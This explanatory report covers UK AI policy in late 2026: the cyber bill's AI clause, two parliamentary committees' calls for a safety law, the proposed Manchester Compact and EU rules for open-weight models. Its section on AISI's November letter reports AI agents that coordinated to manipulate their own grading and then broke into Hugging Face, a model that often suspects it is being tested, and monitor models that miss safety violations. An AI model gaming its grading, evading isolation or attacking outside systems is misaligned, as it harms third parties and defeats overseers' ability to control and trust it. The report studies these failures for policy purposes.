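The short bill would have applied to a developer because of what its model could do, whereas the cyber bill applies because of who depends on the model. A simple program that controls a power station could therefore matter more to a regulator than the most capable model. That is sensible in a law about essential services, but thousands of British offices could use a frontier model for months before its developer came under the bill.

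Starting with incidents has some merit, because real failures teach investigators things that laboratory tests miss. Air accident investigators have made flying much safer by publishing what they learn from crashes. But air safety also depends on regulators certifying aircraft before they carry passengers, and Britain still has no equivalent step for frontier models. The month after the clause appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap in British law, and the business secretary has rejected a law on testing.

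### Scrutiny, delay and the bill's last stages

Smith's best argument is that the government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Narayan had told Parliament two weeks earlier that he was considering changes, so it is a little unfair to say the government acted "quietly". But peers had only a week to study the text of Britain's first powers over foreign AI developers. The later regulations may get even less scrutiny, because Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them.

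She also warns that regulation could make Britain lose access to the best foreign models, which it needs for cyber defence as well as for business. In the week she was writing, researchers using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The government's experience supports her point about cyber defence. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

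Her figures on delay support her case less well. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so most of its delays must have had other causes. The EU's AI Act may explain some of the difference, but a clause that applies mainly to suppliers of essential services is much less burdensome than the Act.

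Ministers defend the clause as part of making Britain "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence", in Narayan's words. The bill is a reasonable place to start for that purpose, since regulators already supervise the organisations an attacker would most like to reach. It is less clear that those regulators can judge a frontier model, because an energy or water regulator would need help from AISI's specialists to make sense of a developer's test results.

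The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. The Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Once the two houses agree on a text, the bill needs only royal assent to become law. AI developers will have to wait for the consultation and the regulations to find out what they must do.

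## The parliamentary proposals for a UK AI safety law

The AI clause in the cyber bill will mainly affect developers of models that essential services depend on. Two parliamentary committees want a law that covers AI developers directly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one on 14 September 2026. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for frontier AI and proposes a regulator that could block a model's release. Neither committee can make the government act, but ministers are expected to reply.

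The business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The committee argues that safety rules would help the economy. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth. That would mean from about £12 billion up to £38 billion of extra output each year. The committee says Britain will gain this only if people and businesses trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust.

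Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had already told the human rights committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. So the government and the business committee disagree mainly about whether trust requires a law. The OECD figures don't show which side is right, because they estimate the benefits of adopting AI, not the effect of regulation on adoption.

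### What MPs heard from inside the companies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels that the committee questioned on 13 October. The first included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left OpenAI, and the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The second included policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third included the director of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and two senior officials.

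Kokotajlo told the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly in creating superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually every task. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that OpenAI had blocked the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

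Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture may have changed since, so his and Kokotajlo's evidence doesn't show how dangerous any particular model was in 2026. It is better evidence that a company's public statements can leave out what its researchers believe, which matters if a government has only those statements to rely on.

Before the session, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had told the four companies that it might ask whether a company should decide for itself if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, whether the companies would accept mandatory incident reporting, and what would prevent a race to the bottom on safety (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Byrne said afterwards that the session had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed, according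 to the committee.

Byrne wants a law, so his summary is not neutral, but other evidence also suggests that the industry is divided. On 30 November Andy Burnham told him that some people in the AI companies now thought intervention was needed. Burnham had been speaking to leading developers, including Anthropic, according to the exchange Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

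The officials admitted on 13 October that the government had not decided how or when to act. Narayan (2026) had told Byrne in a letter three weeks earlier that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee starts with the lack of any official definition of unacceptable harm. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the governments that promised shared ones in Seoul never produced them. The committee wants the government to define the harms and the acceptable level of risk, because such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This is probably the hardest gap to fill, but several of the others depend on it. For example, a regulator that blocks a model as too dangerous will have to show a court what that means.

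The second gap is that AISI has no legal right to examine models. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI in the Commons for engaging with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. By September Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The committee wants statutory powers of access. A law would have to define access, since a company could satisfy a loosely worded duty by offering two days of use through a chat window. A serious test needs more time and a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

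The third gap is that outsiders often cannot check companies' claims about their own safety. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company's use of AI. The committee wants independent verification, which goes beyond testing a model because the verifier also has to look at how the company works, for example whether staff followed its safety framework. Burnham agrees with the principle and has suggested embedding independent experts in the companies.

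The committee also finds too few controls on what companies do before they release a model, and wants enforceable rules on containment. It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers escapes from a test, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, so a British law that clearly covered them would go further. The problem is growing. AISI warned Burnham on 29 November that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. But most of this work happens in the United States, and British inspectors could visit Google DeepMind's offices in London far more easily than an American data centre.

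Fifth, a developer can release a model in Britain without first giving the authorities any evidence that it is safe. The committee wants developers to have to provide that evidence before release. This duty would require the developer to make the case for safety, whereas a right of access leaves AISI to find the faults. The committee's summary calls this "safety-proof evidence", but strict proof is impossible because no set of tests can rule out an ability that the testers failed to bring out. The EU more realistically asks for a report explaining why the provider considers the risks acceptable.

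Another committee had already pressed the government on incident reporting, the sixth gap. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan on 4 September what reporting rules applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. AI developers in Britain have no general duty to report such incidents, and the business committee wants one. In its questions to the four companies, it gave deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs of failing human control as examples of what they might have to report. These can all happen inside a company without harming anyone outside it, so the cyber bill's rules for essential services would not cover many of them.

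The seventh gap is the lack of any power to halt a release. The proposed regulator would have this power. The eighth gap concerns open-weight models. The committee wants stronger safeguards for them because their release cannot be reversed.

The ninth gap is liability and redress. If a lender rejects a loan application because of a fault in an AI model, the applicant may have to find out whether the lender, the software company that built the tool or the developer of the model was responsible, and could run out of money before getting an answer. The committee considers the present arrangements inadequate.

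Finally, the committee wants better protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo's evidence shows why this matters to its other proposals, because an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a company left a bad result out of its safety evidence. Britain can provide only part of this protection on its own, because most of the leading developers' employees work in the United States, where British employment law does not usually protect them.

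### A regulator that could stop a release

If AISI considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what happens. The committee proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or stop a model's release, or withdraw the model later. Delay would probably be the most useful of these powers. AISI usually finds weaknesses that a company can fix, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and a regulator could require the fix before release. Withdrawal would work only for closed models.

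The two bodies would be separate because AISI learns a great deal from companies that cooperate voluntarily, and their engineers may be less candid with a body that can block their products. The committee says AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent must both be "protected and strengthened".

Separating the regulator from AISI may not protect that cooperation very well. The regulator would need to understand a model before blocking it, and AISI's staff already do this work. If the regulator relied on AISI's findings, companies would soon treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator. If it hired its own testers, it would compete with AISI for the same few people.

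ControlAI, a campaign group, would prefer to turn AISI itself into an independent regulator with powers to enforce safety standards. That would avoid duplication, but AISI could no longer be a purely cooperative institute.

Money and independence would be problems under either plan. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, worried that British regulators were under-resourced compared with the major developers, according to Computer Weekly. Onwurah's letter raised a concern about independence at ARIA, a public research funding agency. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Few people know enough about frontier AI to run a regulator, and AI companies want to hire many of them.

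The regulator's powers would also stop at the border, so someone abroad could still use a banned model against Britain. The committee therefore does not rely on a regulator alone. It proposes five approaches that the government should combine:

- Targeted laws and regulations would deal with known risks, but lawmakers have to recognise a risk before they can write a rule about it.
- A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm could also cover risks that nobody has listed. British employers have had a general duty to protect their workers since 1974. A developer might not know exactly what such a duty requires until a regulator or court tells it.
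- A digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies, although someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to seek one.
- Making it a crime to misuse a model for harm could deter users. It would do nothing about a model that breaks out of a test without anyone telling it to.
- International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety, could cover developers abroad but would take longest to agree.

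The committee wants a government strategy that explains how existing and new laws would work together. That makes sense, but ministers should not wait until they have all five. Peter Kyle delayed a short testing bill in 2025 to add copyright, and neither version reached Parliament.

### The human rights committee's case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about how AI systems already affect people. The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent. It also heard about systems for profiling prisoners that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy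 for harm.

These harms are difficult to put right under existing law. People often do not know that an AI system affected a decision about them, and even if they do, the system may be too opaque for anyone to explain the result. Several laws might apply, including those on data protection and equality, but no single body coordinates the regulators that enforce them. The committee calls this "patchy and confused".

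The committee also objects that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. For instance, a small recruitment firm that buys a screening tool cannot inspect how the developer trained the underlying model, but may be liable for the tool's bias. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

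The human rights committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, and a ban on emotion inference software, which claims to detect what a person feels, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee also wants a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain. Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, explains that the law would be risk-based, with heavier duties where the risks are greater. This approach resembles the EU's AI Act more than Labour's short bill.

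| | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress |
| Who would have duties | Mainly frontier developers | Developers, deployers and others in the supply chain |
| Regulator | Separate from AISI, with power to delay, stop or withdraw a model | A single independent body for AI as a whole |
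| Before release | Access for testing, and evidence of safety | Due diligence by developers |
| After harm occurs | Incident reports, liability and redress | An effective remedy for the person harmed |
| Bans | Criminal offences for misusing models | A ban on emotion inference |

Despite their different starting points, both committees want a statute, a regulator with legal powers, and to stop developers from leaving their customers to deal with the consequences. The business committee's proposals on redress and digital rights overlap with much of what the human rights committee proposes. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, is also worried about the most extreme risks. He introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Private members' bills like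 this one rarely become law.

The two sets of priorities compete mainly for time and staff. If one regulator were responsible for both Anthropic's next model and every employer that uses AI to hire, complaints about hiring could easily take up most of its attention. The priorities also require different expertise. A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen will learn almost nothing about whether a police force's facial recognition misidentifies Black people. Finding that out requires studying the system in use.

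The human rights committee and security testers may also disagree about openness. The committee wants people to know how AI systems affect them, while testers have good reason to keep the details of an unfixed weakness secret. A law could require organisations to publish how they use AI but allow confidential reports on dangerous abilities.

Passing a short frontier law first and a broader one afterwards would be easiest. The human rights committee could reasonably object to that order, since the harms it describes are happening now and a second bill might never come. But a combined bill would have to settle the rules on policing, employment, data protection and frontier testing together, and could end up like Kyle's bill.

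### Would a law cost Britain its access to frontier models?

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

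Officials fear, more narrowly, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. AISI's testing is worth protecting. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, which is useful for a government to know while it is still repairing its own systems.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since Parliament already does this for imported cars and medicines. But Reynolds was predicting what companies would do, and a developer could decide that the British market was not worth the trouble.

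The EU's experience gives Byrne some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to far more than handing over a model for testing. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures also support him, because the EU's rate of delayed releases is only four percentage points above Britain's. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, it would account for delays to about one release in 25, and Europe's data protection and competition rules probably explain some of the difference.

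This comparison has limits. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so companies will accept stricter rules to stay in it. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, and the companies may behave differently after the first large fine. The Act also leaves pre-release testing to the providers, so nobody has seen how they would respond in Europe to a duty to give a government laboratory every frontier model before release.

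The evidence on early access is closer to the officials' view. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models when, by Cavanaugh and Singer's account, nobody in the EU did, so a cooperative institute seems to have gained access earlier than a regulator. But the US government interrupted AISI's access that autumn, even though no British law had provoked it. If it did so again, a testing duty might not get AISI the model, because an American company would probably obey its own government and delay the British release. Under the voluntary system, the company could release the model in Britain untested.

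Reynolds's claim that no country could pass such a law alone is too strong. California, a single state, passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance around the world. California has an advantage over Britain because several leading developers are based there and cannot easily leave. Its law also relies mainly on transparency and does not require government testing. Reynolds's claim is more plausible if he means that Britain cannot control the whole industry by itself, but a law on models sold in Britain would not need to.

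Some companies now want compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says that governments should test models at the "true frontier" before release and that it is time for the law to require this. This position is partly convenient for Microsoft, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models and would bear most of the burden. Its support still makes a general boycott of any country with a testing law less likely. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had also called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds could accept a norm without a law, but a developer rushing to release a model could then ignore it.

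Parliament could reduce the risk to access by limiting the duty to the few most capable models and setting a short deadline for AISI to finish its tests. It could also accept results from a trusted partner such as the American testing centre, so that developers don't have to repeat the same work for each government. Britain would then depend on American officials to share their findings, and after the events of that autumn it would need a written commitment from them to do so.

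## The proposed Manchester Compact and the UK's 2027 G20 presidency

The Manchester Compact is an agreement on AI safety that Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to reach in Manchester in November 2027. It has no text yet, but Burnham has named four "guardrails" it should contain, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is to propose international standards to go with them. Ministers have meanwhile put off a British law, so the Compact is their main response to the gaps MPs found in the UK's own rules.

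### From New York to Westminster

Burnham raised the idea in September 2026, on the eve of his first UN General Assembly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham argued Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise. Burnham did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure Donald Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

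In his speech on 22 September, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" on safety and transparency. According to Koopman, he compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home.

The G20 cannot pass laws. After 2008 its leaders backed stricter rules for banks, but these had no legal force until national parliaments and regulators adopted them. Every large economy already had a bank supervisor with legal powers, whereas Britain has no such supervisor for frontier AI. If Burnham fully follows the 2008 model he cites, he will need the domestic law that his government has put off.

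By 30 November Burnham sounded more alarmed. He told the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the Commons select committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He had spent part of the weekend asking Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. The Prime Minister's Office announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries.

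### The AISI letter of 29 November

Burnham had just received de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page warning from the institute's two directors. They told him there were "no known methods" to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026).

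Part of their evidence concerns speed. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, each researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year (ai-monitor, *#waskannschonpassieren*, 2026). The companies supplied these figures themselves, and "led" could mean several things. But if Anthropic counted the same way both times, the rise is hard to explain by definitions alone.

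AISI's measurements show that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone used to double every eight months. By February it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, as Woollacott reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). Even at five months per doubling, the length would grow more than fivefold between the letter and the Manchester summit.

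The rest of the evidence concerns oversight, and it is more worrying:

- About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged some 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them.
- AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check another model's work for known safety violations. It missed 19 per cent of them, and 51 per cent when it could also see the other model's written reasoning.
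- In 85 per cent of AISI's test runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this.
- In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own grading. Some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

Anthropic's 50 records would matter less if software could reliably pick out the ones people need to read, but the second result suggests that it can't yet. Strangely, more information made the checking worse, perhaps because the other model's reasoning contained plausible excuses for what it had done. The third result weakens AISI's main tool, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

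De Zoete and Burnikell thought that human oversight could fall behind what AI can do unless something changes. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" and did not claim that humans will lose control.

### What the four guardrails would require

The government has published the guardrails as four short phrases without explaining what duties would follow from them. The quotations in this table come from the Prime Minister's Office, and the duties are the most natural reading of the quoted phrases.

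| Guardrail | What a developer would have to do | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" | Monitor its models, including those it uses only internally, and be able to shut them down quickly | Decide who can order a shutdown, and on what grounds |
| Transparency: developers are open about risks and "quick to report incidents" | Disclose what it knows about severe risks, and report incidents by a deadline | Name a body to receive the reports, inform the public and warn other countries |
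| Verification: "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" | Give outsiders access to its models, records and staff | Choose or approve the experts, and accept checks made in other countries |
| Benefit: AI serves science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors" | Screen customers, block misuse and protect weights from theft | Prosecute misuse and support useful research |

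Read literally, the first guardrail is impossible to meet. If no known method makes a model consistently do what its developers intend, every frontier developer would be in breach from the first day. The part about stepping in is more realistic, because a developer can monitor its agents, limit their access and practise shutting them down. It would have required OpenAI to notice its 1,200 agents well before the fifth day.

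Incident reporting is the easiest of the four to turn into a rule, because the EU's Code of Practice already sets deadlines of two to 15 days that other governments could copy. Britain has no general requirement for AI developers to report incidents, so to keep its own Compact it would have to legislate for one or rely on developers to report voluntarily.

The word "can" in the third guardrail is ambiguous. It could mean that experts check only when a developer invites them, as AISI does today, or that they can insist on checking, which would require Britain to pass the kind of testing law that the business secretary has rejected. The fourth guardrail is so broad that almost any government or company could claim to comply with it.

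None of the four specifies what happens when a check goes badly. The business committee wants a regulator that could stop a release, but the published guardrails don't include that power unless "step in" covers it. They also set no limit on recursive self-improvement, although fear of it prompted Burnham's appeal. In September, several heads of state issued the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, replied in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement.

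A limit would be hard to define when AI already leads a quarter of one company's research. As a modest start, the second guardrail could include a requirement that developers regularly report the share of their research led by AI, using a common method.

### The MI6 chief and the King

In early December, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called for routine testing before release. This would improve on the third guardrail, which does not specify when the experts make their checks. But it would not solve the problem AISI described, because developers use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

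On 4 December King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the publication of the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. He had invited AI leaders, including Hassabis and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to the Scottish estate of that name in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then worked out the text in confidential talks. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises its content:

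- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Nobody should have unaccountable power over the technology.
- Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
- The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
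- It can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

The text also asks developers to address "potential existential risks", according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

It is less clear who agreed to the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes them as a statement that powerful AI companies "have put their names to". However, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people contributed, but does not list any signatories. OpenAI is the only developer with an endorsement in the announcement. George Osborne, the former chancellor who now runs its work with governments, welcomed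 the principles and said that those building AI had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress".

The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and the Ditchley Foundation did not mean them as a system of regulation. Thesis9 suggests that critics could later quote them against the companies. That is a small gain, since critics can already quote the far more specific Seoul commitments, which several of the same companies have since weakened. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but listed work that engineers still have to do, and his list is closer to a draft of the Compact than the principles are. He said engineers have to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, keep testing and monitoring it, and be ready to intervene.

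### Whether the G20 would agree

The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the Compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead efforts to prevent a loss of control of AI, but only with the support of both countries.

The United States looks like the bigger obstacle. A few hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". He has also used his G20 presidency, which ends with a summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, to promote this approach. In early September, all G20 members backed American-led principles that favour innovation, existing sector regulators, and rules about demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*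 (2026). As a member, Britain had therefore accepted these principles less than three weeks before Burnham asked the UN for global standards.

He can still argue that the two fit together. The break-in at Hugging Face was a demonstrated harm, and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may prove to be another. Recursive self-improvement without human involvement has not happened, so it counts as hypothetical under the American principles. AISI will publish its standards before the Miami summit, and they should show which of these threats Britain means to put first.

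Washington accepts testing in principle, and its own centre tests American models before release, but it has resisted giving other governments a say. It is therefore more likely to agree that countries should share incident reports or accept each other's test results than that foreign experts should have a right to inspect American laboratories.

China has signed three of the four summit declarations and backed the American principles, so it would probably accept a general text. Inspection would be much harder to agree on, because each power would want proof that the other was complying and neither would want to open its own laboratories first. A broker could in theory help, and Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain is "a voice" without being one of the two countries leading the world in AI. But Beijing may doubt Britain's independence,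 because AISI depends on American companies for its early access to models, and the White House interrupted that access in the autumn.

The EU would have to change the least, since the AI Act and its Code of Practice already require incident reports, risk assessments and some outside evaluation of the most capable models. It would most likely worry that the global standard would be weaker than its own law, and that developers would then cite that standard in Brussels as the reasonable alternative. If AISI's standards follow the Code closely, companies could use much of the same paperwork for both.

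Developers have a commercial reason to want one set of rules instead of dozens, and Microsoft already supports compulsory testing. Burnham has asked developers to work with AISI on the standards. This is sensible because developers know the technology best, but it also gives them a chance to make the standards match what they already do.

### A smaller group, or a convention

If the G20 can agree only on something vague, Britain could start with fewer countries, for instance by joining the six governments behind November's declaration on evaluating frontier models. The group could share incident reports, pool testers and require the same evidence of safety for access to its members' markets. Together with the EU, it would be too large a market for most developers to abandon. Countries without testers could use Burnham's offer of help from AISI. But the group could not inspect an American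 or Chinese company without that company's consent, and AISI's letter was mostly about what happens inside these companies.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a global convention on AI safety and security that, unlike the summit declarations, would be binding. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one as part of its 2027 G20 presidency.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding treaty in the field, gives some idea of what the committee could expect. Its principles cover dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and complain to an authority. Governments must also have the risks assessed and reduced, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether some uses need a moratorium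 or ban.

Its exemptions remove much of what worries AISI:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
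- It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

Under the third exemption, the treaty might not cover a model that escaped from a test and broke into a website. The fourth could let a government deal with OpenAI or DeepSeek largely as it liked.

Negotiations began in 2022, without China. Britain, the United States and the EU all signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The EU has since ratified it, but several of the 21 signatories have not. The United States signed under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

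A convention based on Burnham's guardrails would have to cover private developers directly and apply to their unreleased models, two of the areas where the Council of Europe's treaty is weakest. Even that weaker treaty took more than two years to negotiate among mostly friendly governments. By November 2027 the G20 could realistically agree to open talks on a convention, but probably not to sign one.

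## How the EU rules treat open-weight models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for models that anyone can download, a category the four guardrails for the Manchester Compact do not mention. Developers of free and open-source models can skip some of the Act's paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case they have the same duties as developers of closed models. Several of those duties are very hard to carry out once strangers have copies of the weights.

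### Which duties fall away

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from two of the four duties in Article 53: preparing technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU developers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for exempting open models from some documentation requirements. Open models help research and economic growth, and their public weights and descriptions already provide much of the transparency the documentation is meant to ensure.

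Public weights do not show which books and websites a developer used for training, or whether it respected authors' opt-outs. Providers of open models must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the summary is compulsory for free and open-source models.

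The exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk. According to Recital 104, in the Act's explanatory preamble, transparency and an open licence are then not enough to exempt the provider. This is logical, because being able to inspect a model does not make it less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The provider must meet the duties it had been spared and also assess and reduce the risks under Article 55.

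The Act has a separate exemption for finished products. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An open-source chatbot must still tell people this, even if its model qualifies for the exemption in Article 53.

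### What counts as free and open

The Act requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission explains what each right means:

- Access: anyone interested can get the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- Use: the provider does not charge for use or restrict it through its intellectual property rights. It may require credit, and may require people who pass the model on to keep the same terms.
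- Modification: anyone can alter the model freely.
- Distribution: anyone can pass on the model or an altered version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

A licence that lacks any of these rights does not qualify. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring another licence above a certain number of users.

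The guidelines are less clear about safety terms. One passage allows almost no restrictions on use, while another allows terms that prohibit uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on designing biological weapons would surely be allowed. It is harder to predict whether a ban on all military use, like Meta's, would be, because it also excludes harmless uses.

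A provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. This includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, and offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment unless the provider uses the data strictly for security, so a provider could lose the exemption over a sign-up form that feeds a marketing list. A provider may still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model works without them.

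Finally, the provider has to publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The description must cover its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build the model into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data.

Several well-known "open" models fail this test. Meta's Llama licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for separate permission. The guidelines rule out this kind of term, however few companies it affects. Llama 3.1 405B could not be exempt anyway because it is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the licence means Meta must complete the full paperwork for smaller Llama models too. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Mistral has released some models under the similarly permissive Apache licence and others for research only,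 so it can claim the exemption for only some of its open-weight models.

### Three invented releases

Suppose a start-up in Toronto trains a language model with 2 × 10^23 operations and posts it online under the Apache licence. The model is just large enough to count as general-purpose and far too small to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The start-up needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but it is exempt from appointing a representative in the EU. It still has to describe the model publicly to qualify for the exemption, which therefore saves less work than it seems to.

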